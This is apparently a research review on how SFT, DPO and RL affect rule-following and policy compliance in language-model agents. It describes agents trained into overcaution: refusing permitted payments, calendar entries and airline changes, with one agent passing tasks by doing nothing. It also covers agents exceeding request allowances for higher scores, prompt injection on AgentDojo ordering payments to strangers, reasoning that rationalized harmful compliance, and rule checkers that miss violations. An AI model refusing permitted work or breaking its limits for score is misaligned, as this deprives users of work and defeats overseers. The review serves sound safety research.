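Lin and colleagues investigated why SFT fails in this way. They reproduced the collapse in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Their first demonstrations contained only the next move or the finished equation, without any reasoning. The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves up, down, left and right. The test puzzles were equally hard, but their prompts renamed the moves with the letters A to D, the numbers 1 to 4, or an arbitrary set in which an asterisk meant up and M meant right.

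During SFT, success with the new names rose briefly and then dropped to nearly zero. The share of moves that used a permitted name, whether or not the move was good, was high early in training and then fell quickly. Both models could follow the list of commands at first, but lost this ability as they got better at the puzzle.

The frozen-prompt hypothesis attributes this to training prompts that never change. When the instructions are always the same, a model that goes straight from the grid to the word "up" has the same low loss as one that finds that word in the instructions, so SFT doesn't push the model to keep using them.

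To test the hypothesis, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments," in which the prompt gives the new names but the scoring program accepts only the old ones. A model confused by the unfamiliar instructions would fail here too, while one that still solved the puzzle but answered in the old words would score about as well as in training.

Qwen solved 98% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, none of those with renamed commands, and 93% of those in the fake environment. Llama solved 92%, 0% and 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instruction. Llama did the same in the card game, scoring 71% under the training rule and 68% in the fake environment.

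Qwen did not fit the pattern in the card game. It solved 61% of hands under the training rule and 23% when face cards counted as 5, but only 1% in the fake environment, so it had not simply kept counting face cards as 10. The hypothesis therefore has strong support in three of the four cases, but this one needs another explanation.

### Varied prompts and written-out reasoning

If fixed prompts cause the problem, varying them should solve it. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues assigned four random words to the four moves and stated the assignment in the prompt, so a model that ignored the instructions could no longer predict the answer. For the card game, they trained on several face-card rules, such as counting the jack, queen and king all as 8, or as 7, 8 and 9. They also made a second set of demonstrations with the reasoning written out before the answer, and tested varied prompts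 and written reasoning separately and together.

The table shows the share of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen solved.

| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| SFT with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
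| RL | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

With varied prompts, answer-only SFT went from complete failure to scores of at least 0.84, using the same loss function and no reward. This is hard to reconcile with the view that imitation inherently leads to memorization. Varied prompts also worked much better than a penalty on moving away from the starting weights. At its strongest, the penalty raised Llama's scores on the renamed versions to between 0.48 and 0.67. As the penalty grew, Llama's score on the original version fell from 0.93 to 0.77.

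The card game gives a less tidy result. These are again Qwen's success rates:

| Training | Face cards 10 (as in training) | Face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| SFT with reasoning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
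| RL | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Varied prompts helped a lot when face cards counted as 5. They made almost no difference when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. One model's score rose from 0.06 to 0.07, and Llama's rose from 0 to 0.06. Adding reasoning without varying the training prompts raised both models' scores to 0.86.

A rule that makes a king worth 5 uses only numbers the model has practiced with, while one that makes it worth 13 also requires new arithmetic, which a model can't work through first if it has to write the equation immediately. The original card test therefore seems to have combined two problems, reading the rule and calculating under it. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Their own results support this for renamed commands and familiar card values,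 but not for the original card test.

The harder Sokoban puzzles show the same division. On a ten-by-ten grid with two boxes, varying the prompts alone lowered Qwen's success rate from 0.19 to 0.09, but adding reasoning as well raised it to 0.40.

Both problems could occur when a model has a limited allowance of requests. The model may fail to notice that the allowance is now four requests instead of nine. Or it may notice but miscount, because two accounts share the allowance and one has already used three. Varied demonstrations would probably help with the first failure, and demonstrations that show the counting would probably help with the second.

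### How fair the comparison with RL was

Lin and colleagues compare RL with their best SFT recipe in 28 tests across both tasks and both models, not counting the fake environments. SFT did better in 27. The exception is the five-card version of the card game with Llama, where RL solved 37% of hands and SFT solved 23%. With Qwen, SFT solved 29% of five-card hands and RL solved 22%.

The best SFT recipe depends indirectly on RL, because its reasoning demonstrations came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model trained with RL. This score is therefore limited evidence of what SFT can achieve alone.

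The answer-only demonstrations do not have this problem, since search programs can produce them. SFT's clearest advantage over RL in the study was on the renamed Sokoban commands, where SFT on those demonstrations with varied prompts scored 0.92, 0.89 and 0.84, against 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55 for RL. But in the card game with face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the same kind of SFT scored 0.07 and RL scored 0.80.

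It is also unclear whether RL used varied prompts. Lin and colleagues describe them as an addition to SFT, and say only that the RL data used the same underlying task configurations. If the RL prompts were fixed, the fair comparison is with SFT on reasoning demonstrations and fixed prompts, which scored 0.73, 0.80 and 0.22 on the renamed commands. In that comparison, RL was slightly behind on one version, slightly ahead on another and well ahead on the third. If the RL prompts varied, RL's scores look much worse. An RL run with explicitly varied prompts would resolve this, but the table doesn't include one.

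The RL runs had other handicaps. The models earned no reward at first, so the researchers started them with ten steps of SFT on the reasoning demonstrations. In Sokoban, the reward was 1 for choosing the same move as the expert solution and at most 0.1 for any other move, even if it would also have solved the puzzle. RL is supposed to be distinguished by the model's freedom to find its own solution, and this reward removes much of that freedom. Llama's RL run reached only 0.43 on the original puzzle, which means it had not learned the game, so its scores of 0.18, 0.28 and 0.10 on the renamed versions are weak evidence about generalization.

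Finally, the researchers chose which checkpoint to report for each method by comparing the checkpoints' average scores on the same tests that appear in the results. This probably inflates every method's reported scores, and the effect could be largest for methods whose scores fluctuated most during training.

Both studies gave better conditions to the method that won. Chu and colleagues trained SFT models on one rule without written-out reasoning, and Lin and colleagues rewarded RL models for copying. Together, the studies show that the content of the training examples can change the result far more than the choice of method usually does.

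### More demonstrations and longer training

Two later studies make a similar case for reasoning in general, although neither tests a rule change. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that the original experiments used no long written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 math problems with reasoning from a larger model. After one pass through the data, math had improved a lot and other subjects little, and some scores had dropped, which is the usual finding about SFT. After eight passes, the same model had gone from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

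Ren and colleagues also trained on Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints. Training on demonstrations that included reasoning raised the science score to 53.0% but lowered instruction-following accuracy from 64.2% to 61.3%. Weaker models given the same kind of data tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits.

The effect of longer SFT therefore depends on the demonstrations. Extra passes over answers with a fixed prompt destroyed the ability to follow new commands, but performance in new subjects improved when the demonstrations contained long reasoning. A comparison that stops SFT at an arbitrary point can therefore favor either SFT or reinforcement learning.

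*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* examines the effect of the amount of training data. RL generates eight attempts at each problem, while SFT often gets one demonstration. RL on math problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct response per problem did not match that score, but SFT matched it when trained on about 138,000 responses, the same number RL had used. SFT on a mixture of 90% responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model did better than RL.

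About 98,000 of those 138,000 responses had wrong final answers. Training on them still helped, perhaps because a failed solution contains many correct steps. Using this method to teach limits would be dangerous, because the equivalent of a wrong answer is a run that breaks the limit, and SFT would make the model more likely to do the same.

Answer format may account for some of the differences between the models in this study. Several SFT models scored around 1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, where guessing would get about 10%. Wrong choices alone can't explain scores that low. The models most likely didn't give their answers in the form the scorer expected, which would be a failure to follow instructions, like answering "up" when the prompt asks for a letter.

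### When the new rule reverses the right answer

In the card and puzzle tests, most of what a model learns under the old rule remains useful under the new one. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tests a harsher change. Its benchmark, VLM-Fix, shows a model the final board of tic-tac-toe, Reversi, Connect Four or Dots and Boxes and asks who won or who lost. The prompt gives either the standard rule or its inverse, in which three in a row loses or the player with fewer pieces wins. Inverting the rule reverses the correct answer for the same board.

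Before any extra training, 14 models averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones, where guessing would give 50%. The words "winner" and "loser" seem to cause much of this drop. When Alam replaced them with the invented labels KAP and POM, accuracy was 65.4% under the standard rules and 63.1% under the inverse ones. When the prompt added that KAP means a favorable outcome, the gap returned, at 66.2% and 53.5%. The models could apply the reversed rule to the board, but they often answered according to the familiar meaning of winning instead.

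Alam then trained two small Qwen models that handle images, with three and seven billion parameters, by SFT and by GRPO. There were three training sets of 8,192 examples each. The first had only standard rules, the second had only inverse rules, and the third had both but covered only tic-tac-toe and Reversi.

Models trained with either SFT or RL on only one kind of rule, standard or inverse, improved on unseen boards under that rule but did worse than the untrained model under the opposite rule. SFT generally produced larger gains under the trained rule, and RL produced smaller losses under the opposite one. With either method, training on both kinds of rule improved performance on Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, which were not in the training set. On those two games, RL did better under standard rules and SFT did better under inverse rules, most clearly in the larger model.

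The frozen-prompt problem therefore affects RL as well. If every training prompt states that three in a row wins, a model can earn full reward while ignoring that sentence. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that was perfect at the standard game but ignored the stated rule would score zero when the rule is inverted.

RL's smaller loss is only weak evidence in its favor. RL also learned less of the trained rule, and Alam ran it with a KL penalty and a much lower learning rate than SFT, so it may have changed the model less. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy on the trained rule would be more informative.

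This result seems to conflict with the gains that Chu and colleagues found after RL on a single rule, but the difference is probably due to how much the old and new tasks share. Better arithmetic helps whether a king is worth 10 or 13, and recognizing a landmark helps whether the next command is "east" or "right". In VLM-Fix, recognizing a row of three still helps, but the last step is reversed, so strengthening the old habit produces more wrong answers.

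A change in a limit can leave the agent's task much the same or reverse the right action. If an allowance drops from nine requests to four, the agent still has to do the same counting and planning. But if one work order forbids an outside service and the next permits it, an agent trained only on the first kind may refuse to use the service when it should. Alam's evidence suggests that RL would not necessarily prevent this over-avoidance. The obvious remedy, for both RL and supervised fine-tuning, is to train on both kinds of order and state each time whether the service is permitted. VLM-Fix suggests that the benefit could extend to tasks outside the training set, although its evidence comes from board games, which are very different from office work.

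### Following a rule when breaking it would pay

In all the rule-change tests above except the fake environments, the model had to follow the stated rule to get a correct answer. A model gains nothing by counting a king as 10 when it is worth 13, so its answer shows whether it understood the rule and could apply it. By contrast, an agent allowed nine requests may understand the limit and still send a tenth, because the extra work raises its score.

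An agent that has learned to skip the part of the prompt that states its allowance can respect a changed allowance only by luck. The puzzle experiments are therefore a good reason to distrust any training set in which the limit never varies, whether it consists of demonstrations or RL tasks.

They also suggest a useful control for tests of limits, which is to run the same task in a version where exceeding the limit earns no extra score. An agent that breaks the limit equally often in both versions probably has trouble reading or counting. If it breaks the limit mainly when doing so raises its score, better-worded prompts are unlikely to be enough.

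The fake environment resembles the problem of limits because its prompt states one rule and its scorer enforces another. Lin and colleagues used it only for testing, but a developer could accidentally create the same mismatch in training by rewarding finished work without penalizing the model for exceeding the allowance in the prompt. RL would then reward the model for disregarding the instruction, however much the wording varied. This could not happen under the training rule in the card and navigation experiments, because the verifier and the prompt agreed on what was correct. Those experiments therefore show how RL behaves when the reward enforces the rule, which a developer cannot take for granted with a limit.

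Demonstrations of runs that respect the limits would not give the model that incentive, but even good reasoning in them does not guarantee that the model will learn to respect limits. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long math reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even as Qwen3-14B's accuracy at following ordinary instructions rose from 64.2% to 68.9%. While reasoning, the models made excuses, such as that the request was for educational purposes, and then wrote the harmful content. Safety fell much more when the demonstrations included reasoning than when they did not.

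That study did not test RL, and refusing a harmful request is different from giving up a higher score. Still, it is evidence against assuming that whatever helps a model apply a new card rule will also help it keep to a limit. A model can use written-out reasoning to work out what a king is worth, but also to justify making an exception for the tenth request. Demonstrations meant to prevent this would have to show an agent recognizing a gain and turning it down, and the test tasks would have to offer such a gain.

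## Compliant examples against labelled violations in tool-using agents

Shenfeld and colleagues found that negative examples had no effect on how much a model forgets, which left open whether they help it learn a limit. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) comes close to answering that with an experiment on tool-using agents. Yu first trained an agent to imitate its own successful attempts, then trained it on pairs in which one attempt complied with a policy and the other violated it. All the attempts came from the same model, so the source of the data cannot explain the results. Imitation lowered the violation rate a little, and adding the labelled violations lowered it a lot. But the agent also stopped taking nearly all the permitted actions that the policy's rules covered, which makes the lower rate much less impressive.

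### A written policy turned into a checker

The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to handle a person's banking, travel bookings, or office files and email. In an attacked run, some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions, such as an order to pay a stranger. Researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that obeys these instructions acts without the user's authority, even if it also finishes the user's task.

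AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, wrote a one-page policy for each area and converted it into fixed rules. In each of five passes, a language model with 26 billion parameters reads every sentence of the policy and proposes rules, choosing from a short list of conditions. Ordinary software then keeps the rules that appear in most passes, and repairs or discards rules that could never work. In a retail policy, for example, one proposed rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in.

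Banking and travel have three rules each, and office work has four. In banking, the agent may send money only to a recipient whom the user named or who already appears in the account's history, it may set a new password only if the user supplied it, and it may make no change the user did not ask for. The rules cover tools for payments, bookings, emails, calendar entries and deletions, among others, but some tools that change things, such as the one for creating a file, have no rule.

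The checker stores what the user typed separately from what the tools returned, so text planted in a tool's output cannot count as the user naming a recipient. The checker is a fixed program, so Yu could replay any recorded run through it and mark each call it would have blocked. The violation rate on AgentDojo is the share of runs with at least one such call.

Some of the conditions are crude. To decide whether the user requested a change other than a payment, the checker mostly looks for one of twelve words or phrases, such as "update", "schedule" or "cancel". One user asked the agent to "add an event", which contains none of them, so the checker counted the requested calendar entry as a violation. The checker also fails to flag an injected payment to someone the user has paid before.

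### Imitation first, then violations

The agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Yu set aside 30% of the tasks in each area for testing, 23 in all. On the remaining tasks, the untrained agent attempted each combination of task and planted instruction four times, and it also attempted the tasks without an attack. This produced 2,351 recorded runs. The test tasks were new to the agent, but the attackers' goals were the same as in training.

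Yu then used rejection sampling to fine-tune the agent on its own successful runs. One version kept up to eight successful runs per task, whether or not they broke a rule. Another kept only successful runs that broke no rules.

The preference stage started from the model that had imitated compliant successes. Yu trained it with DPO on 113 pairs, each matching a compliant success, the preferred run, with a run at the same task that contained a violation. Yu cut off the violating run right after the turn with the first forbidden call, so that the training signal would fall on that call. An extra SFT term on the compliant run should limit DPO's tendency to make both runs less likely.

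Three comparison models started from the same imitation model and used the same preferred runs and settings, but different negatives. One model's negatives were arbitrary failed runs, another's were failed runs without violations, and the third's were runs in which the attacker achieved the goal of the planted instructions. The table gives results on the test tasks under attack, with the checker recording violations but not blocking them.

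| Training | Violation rate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitating successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Imitating compliant successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then violations as negatives | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Then arbitrary failures as negatives | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Then violation-free failures as negatives | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
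| Then successful attacks as negatives | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

The figures for training on imitating successes and for training with successful attacks as negative examples each come from a single run. The figures for the other trained models are averages of three runs.

Removing violations from the examples made little difference to imitation because there were few to remove. Of the 570 successful runs in the training pool, 499 already had no violations. In 26 of the other 71, the forbidden call made the change the user had requested, so the checker was probably wrong. The two sets of demonstrations were therefore much alike, since both showed the agent finishing its work without labelling the calls to avoid.

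Yu estimated a drop of 22 percentage points from imitation alone to imitation plus violations, with a 95% interval of 8 to 38 calculated by resampling whole tasks. The effect is very likely real, but its size is quite uncertain because there were only 23 test tasks.

### What the controls rule out

DPO adds more training as well as negative examples, so the violation rate could have fallen to 10.3% because of further practice on good runs, or because of any contrast between good and bad ones. The violation-free control tests this by using the same preferred runs and algorithm, but with negative examples that failed the task without breaking a rule. Its violation rate of 31.9% was no better than the 28.8% from imitation alone, so learning to prefer success to failure evidently does not teach the agent to respect the policy.

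This control had 73 pairs, 6 of them from banking, while the main condition had 113 pairs, 30 of them from banking. When Yu reduced the main condition to 73 pairs, its violation rate was 6.2% in a single run, so the number of pairs does not explain the gap, but the mix of areas still differed.

The control with arbitrary failures shows what a developer could achieve without a checker, using only a record of which attempts failed. Failure and violation tend to occur together under attack, and 29 of the 53 distinct failed runs happened to contain a violation. Training on them lowered the rate to 20.2%, about halfway between the other two conditions. In the set of successful attacks, 34 of the 63 distinct runs contained a violation, and training on them gave a similar rate of 22.0%. Some attacks can succeed without breaking a rule, such as a travel attack that only requires the agent to recommend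 something in its answer.

The violation rate therefore fell roughly as the share of negatives containing violations rose. Where Yu cut the runs may also matter. Yu cut the control runs at a random point and the main condition's runs at the forbidden call. With random cuts, the main condition's violation rate was 16.9%, compared with 9.2% in the matching training run. The interval for that difference just touches zero, but if the difference is real, part of the advantage of labelled violations comes from marking where in a run the agent went wrong.

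Few examples were needed to lower the violation rate, which fell from 29.5% after imitation to 17.3% with 28 pairs and 11.8% with 56. The effect carried over when the attack was phrased differently. In that test, 37.7% of the untrained agent's runs contained a violation, compared with 11.0% after training with violations and 33.2% after training with violation-free failures. Each result comes from a single run of the experiment.

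The content of the negative examples mattered a great deal for teaching limits, because a successful run rarely shows the agent the mistake it would otherwise make.

### Office tasks left out of training

In the study's most demanding test of transfer, Yu trained the agent only on banking and travel tasks, then tested it on office tasks with attackers' goals that were not in its training data. The untrained agent broke a rule in 34.8% of these runs. Training on compliant successes alone lowered the rate to 28.8%, and adding violations as negative examples lowered it to 16.7%. An agent trained with violations on all three areas reached 14.1%, so leaving out the office tasks made little difference.

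The six-point gain from imitation may be noise, since each figure comes from one training run and twelve test tasks. The model that imitated compliant runs from all three areas, including office tasks, violated the office rules in 34.8% of runs, the same rate as the untrained model. It would be odd if demonstrations of office work made the agent worse at following office rules.

The larger drop also looks less general when broken down by tool. The table shows the share of office runs that included a forbidden call to each tool, before training and after training on banking and travel with violations as negative examples.

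| Office tool | Was the tool in training? | What the main office rule requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes, with the same requirement | The user named the recipient | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Create a calendar entry | Yes, with a looser requirement | The user named the title and participants | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Delete an email | No | The user asked for some change | 2.6% | 0.0% |
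| Delete a file | No | The user named the file | 3.9% | 8.3% |

Most of the improvement is in emails and calendar entries, which use tools with the same names as those in the travel tasks. File deletion is a better test of whether the agent learned the rule itself, because the tool was unfamiliar. In the travel tasks, the user had to have named the target of an email or booking. Violations rose when the same requirement applied to deleting files.

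Calendar entries show the reverse, with violations falling even though the rule changed. The travel rule required only that the user had asked for some change, while the office rule required the user to have named the title and participants. Familiar tools explain the results better than familiar rules do, although violations also fell for email deletion, another new tool. The numbers for both kinds of deletion are small. The untrained agent's 3.9% for files is about six runs out of 155, so the rise is weak evidence by itself.

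Training on office tasks hardly helped with files either. The agent trained on all three areas made 5.5 forbidden file deletions per 100 office runs, compared with 6.5 before training. Yu interprets the transfer as a tendency not to act on targets that the user did not name, but does not claim that the agent learned the policy's general meaning. The file results give reason to doubt even this narrower interpretation, because an agent that had just become less likely to send emails and create calendar entries would produce much the same results.

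### Far fewer permitted actions

Counting permitted calls too makes this explanation more plausible. The next table shows calls per 100 runs on test tasks under attack, before any training and after training on all three areas with violations as negative examples.

| Tool | Forbidden, before | Forbidden, after | Permitted, before | Permitted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: send money | 91.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
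| Travel: create a calendar entry | 21.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Office: create a calendar entry | 25.8 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Office: create a file (no rule) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The agent kept creating files, which no rule covers, but almost stopped using the tools that have rules. Yu's figures imply about 192 forbidden calls to those tools before training and 23 afterwards, a fall of 88%. Permitted calls fell from about 23 to 1, or 96%. By this count, permitted use of the restricted tools fell at least as much, proportionally, as forbidden use.

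Losing a permitted call does not always hurt the user. The checker allows injected payments to people the user has paid before, so the user probably did not want some of the 24.4 permitted payments per 100 runs. The agent completed 40% of the banking runs both before and after training, which suggests that it gave up little useful work there.

Training clearly hurt performance in travel, where two of the test tasks required the agent to create a calendar entry. The untrained agent completed them in nine of fourteen attacked runs (64.3%), and the trained agent never did. The checker causes some of the problems with these tasks because it fails to recognize one of them, the request to "add an event." But when Yu had the checker block forbidden calls by the untrained agent, the completion rate for the two tasks fell only to 21.4%, so the trained agent had learned a broader ban than the checker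 would have enforced.

This doesn't show in the averages over all three areas. For tasks that require some change, the completion rate barely changed, from 21.5% before training to 21.1% after, because the rate for office work rose from 12.9% to 23.7% while the rate for travel fell sharply. The office gains probably came largely from file tools without rules.

The tradeoff between compliance and task completion was more visible in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Training it to imitate compliant successes lowered its violation rate from 37.3% to 31.4% and raised its task completion rate from 48.6% to 52.5%. Adding violations as negative examples then cut the violation rate to 10.2%, but the completion rate fell to 38.0%.

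One diagnostic suggests that the agents learned more than to avoid forbidden calls. Yu assembled 41 situations from recorded runs, each with a permitted and a forbidden version of the same kind of call. The untrained 8B agent made the forbidden call in 56.1% of them and the permitted call in 19.5%. After training with labelled violations, it never made the forbidden call and made the permitted one in 24.4%. The 4B agent's forbidden calls fell from 19.5% to zero, and its permitted calls rose from 14.6% to 24.4%.

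All ten of the 8B agent's permitted calls were payments or emails. It refused every hotel booking and calendar entry, allowed or not. So it seems to have learned to distinguish allowed from forbidden calls for some tools, and to refuse others entirely. The situations came from training tasks, and 13 of the 41 overlapped with the 8B agent's negative examples, which may explain why it discriminated better here than on the test tasks. The 4B agent had no such overlap, so its result is cleaner. But imitation alone had already raised the 4B agent's permitted calls to 29.3%, and adding negative examples then reduced them.

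### An airline agent that stopped making changes

Over-avoidance was total in a test based on $\tau^2$-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. Yu used its airline tasks, where the agent must describe each change to a booking and get the customer's explicit agreement before making it. The violation rate here is the share of changes that break a rule, as judged by 16 hand-written rules.

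| Training | Tasks passed | Changes per conversation | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
| Imitating a larger model's compliant successes | 23.3% | 0.73 | 40.9% |
| Imitating those and the agent's own successes | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| Then violations as negatives | 31.7% | 0.00 | None made |

Imitation did comparatively well. After training on the larger model's demonstrations, the agent made about 0.3 forbidden changes per conversation, down from 2.8, while permitted changes went from about 0.37 to 0.43. However, the comparison favors imitation because the demonstrations included runs on ten of the twenty test tasks.

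The preference stage started from the best imitation model. After it, the agent made no changes in 60 conversations, yet it still passed 31.7% of the tasks, more than the untrained agent. This was possible because the scoring compares the final state of the booking database with the expected one, and in some tasks the right outcome is to leave the bookings alone. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of this benchmark.

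This agent's failure shows up in the number of changes per conversation, so a developer who looked only at violations and passed tasks could easily have missed it.

The rule itself probably made things worse. A cancellation is forbidden before the customer agrees to it and required afterwards, so the negative examples were largely the same changes the tasks called for. The probability taken from those changes could easily go to more talk or to handing the customer over to a human, since both are always possible in a conversation. Even negative examples chosen without regard to the rules cut the agent's changes from 0.78 to 0.40 per conversation.

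### When the agent needs to see both sides of a rule

Yu proposes that training can avoid this only if a restricted action appears in both permitted and forbidden contexts, because otherwise the data fit both "never send money" and "never send money to someone the user did not name" equally well. The reasoning resembles the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

Payments failed the condition completely, because none of the compliant runs in an enlarged pool of 3,345 training runs contained a payment. The agent had paid a bill in some runs, but the account number was in the bill and not in the user's message, so the checker counted the payment as a violation and Yu's filter removed those runs. A flaw in the checker can therefore keep the agent from seeing a permitted example, even when the task data contain one. For travel emails, the pool had 3 legitimate uses and 120 forbidden ones.

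Calendar entries in travel met the condition, with 25 legitimate uses in the pool, but the agent stopped making them anyway. Yu then rebalanced the data, capping the negatives for each tool at twice its number of legitimate uses. Task completion across all areas rose to 43.9%, with an 11.0% violation rate, but the improvement was in office work. Travel stayed at 16.7%, and the agent still completed no travel task that required a change.

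One likely reason is that DPO learns from pairs, not from the whole pool. Suppose a task needs no calendar entry. The compliant run makes none and the violating run makes a forbidden one, so the model can learn from the pair only that making no entry is better than making one. To teach the boundary, both runs would have to use the calendar, one to add an entry the user requested and the other to add an entry requested only in the planted text. The pool can include many legitimate uses and still contain no such pairs. Matched tasks like those Yang and colleagues built for testing agents might work better as training data.

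Comparing where the violating runs were cut modestly supports this explanation. When Yu cut them at the forbidden call, the agent made 10 of the 41 permitted calls in the diagnostic, compared with 7 when the cuts were random. The agent seems to learn a little more precisely what was wrong when the cut is at the call, though a difference of three calls in a single training run is weak evidence.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents trained by RL can also learn to choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt instead of by what the task needs. The habit largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. That threshold may not apply to policies, but 120 forbidden travel emails out of 123, or about 98%, is far above it.

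### How much this says about reinforcement learning

Yu defines a score, much like Shen's, that rewards a completed task and subtracts a penalty for every forbidden call. Training never optimizes this score and uses it only to sort recorded runs into better and worse. All of those runs date from before the imitation stage, so the agent trained on an earlier version's mistakes and never made new attempts that could have shown the drawbacks of its new caution.

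Training on fresh responses can work much better than training on responses collected in advance. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with DPO on responses collected in advance, and to between 58% and 59% with GRPO or with DPO on fresh responses. These gains were in math, and fresh attempts may not improve compliance in the same way. They could at least help with over-avoidance, since an agent that stopped creating calendar entries would fail tasks and lose reward.

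That correction depends on how the developer sets the reward. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) found that when RL penalized violations but gave no reward for finishing the task, every training run produced an agent that completed nothing. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used GRPO to reward an agent mainly for its score from a rule checker, but also for correct answers. Compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points on unfamiliar procedures, and accuracy rose by 38 points. The tasks tested whether the agent followed a prescribed sequence of steps and contained no planted instructions.

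The order of training also limits the comparison. Every model that learned from violations had first imitated compliant successes, so the experiment measures what violations add to imitation, not how an agent would behave if it learned from violations alone. Both models are small by current standards. A stronger one might need fewer examples to tell a permitted payment from a forbidden one, or might resist most of the planted instructions before any of this training.

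The same checker labelled the training examples and measured the results, so an agent that learned the checker's mistakes along with the policy would still get a good score. For example, the checker misses injected payments to familiar recipients. When Yu and colleagues used it to block forbidden calls by a different agent, that agent still made such payments in 8 of 288 attacked banking runs. They also wrote the travel and office policies with the benchmark's attacks in mind, so the rules probably fit these attacks better than new ones.

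Attack success is a more independent measure, because AgentDojo has its own test of whether the attacker's goal was met. The rate fell from 5.5% after imitation to 0.5% with negatives labelled by the checker, which supports the value of negatives. It does not show that the checker's labels were better than the alternatives, since the rate also fell to 1.2% with arbitrary failures as negatives and to 0.4% with successful attacks as negatives.

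These tests also differ from the hardest limits to teach, which reduce how much work an agent gets done, as a request allowance does. Obeying a planted instruction doesn't help an agent with its own task. The agent has usually mistaken someone else's text for the user's wishes, and it can learn to be suspicious of such text without giving anything up.

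## A reward penalty for exceeding authorization in simulated workflows

Unlike Yu, Shen tested agents on tasks where breaking a limit let them get more done or score higher, and trained them by RL on their own fresh attempts. On tasks like those in training, a penalty for violations made the agents keep to their limits more often than before training, and they still used extra permission when they had it. The effect was weaker on unfamiliar workflows, especially for violations that brought such gains.

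### Tasks where breaking the limit pays

Every task that Shen accepts offers an unauthorized advantage but can also be completed within the limit. If $T$ is the set of all runs the software can execute, $C$ the set of compliant ones and $V$ the score, the advantage exists when

$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \in T \setminus C} V(\tau)$$

If no compliant run could finish the job, an agent might break the limit because it had no other way. It would have no incentive to do so if breaking the limit gave it no advantage.

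One compliant run that reaches the goal proves that the job can be done within the limit. Proving that violating the limit gives an advantage is harder, because it requires a comparison with every possible compliant run, including those nobody has tried. Shen calculates a ceiling that no compliant run can exceed, then executes one violating run that scores above it. For tasks with a request allowance, Shen calculates the ceiling from an easier version of the problem, which keeps the deadline and the total allowance but ignores the order of the jobs and the capacity of each account. Removing restrictions can't lower the best possible score, so no compliant run of the real task can beat the best score on the easier one. Shen also uses this ceiling to decide which violations count as profitable.

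Two groups of tasks matter most here. In resource tasks, the agent completes jobs with a limited number of outside requests, or divides a limited budget across several periods. In reporting tasks, it repairs a piece of work and publishes a test report, which must apply to the current version. The score depends on the report, not the repair. A language model writes up each task as a work order in a different setting, and every order states the limits, in both training and testing.

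### How large the penalty has to be

The penalty $\lambda$ has to exceed the unauthorized advantage. It lowers the best violating score, $V_s^*$, and leaves the best compliant score, $V_c^*$, unchanged, so the best compliant run comes out ahead only when

$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*$$

In one of Shen's workflows, an agent prepares a billing release while its permission to use an outside service comes and goes. The best compliant score is 0.87, and a run that combines unauthorized requests with outdated evidence scores 0.91. A penalty of 0.03 would still leave that run ahead at 0.88, but a penalty of 0.05 would lower it to 0.86, below the best compliant score.

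The condition concerns the best possible runs, but GRPO compares the attempts a model actually makes. Suppose the model's compliant attempts at the billing task only reach 0.80. With a penalty of 0.05, the violating run at 0.86 would still beat them, and training would make it more likely. With a penalty barely above the threshold, the model could therefore learn the violation long before it found the best compliant strategy. Shen avoids this with a penalty of 1, far more than the gap in either example, but doesn't test smaller ones, so the experiments show that a large penalty works but not how small the penalty can be. The condition also assumes that the developer's check catches every violation.

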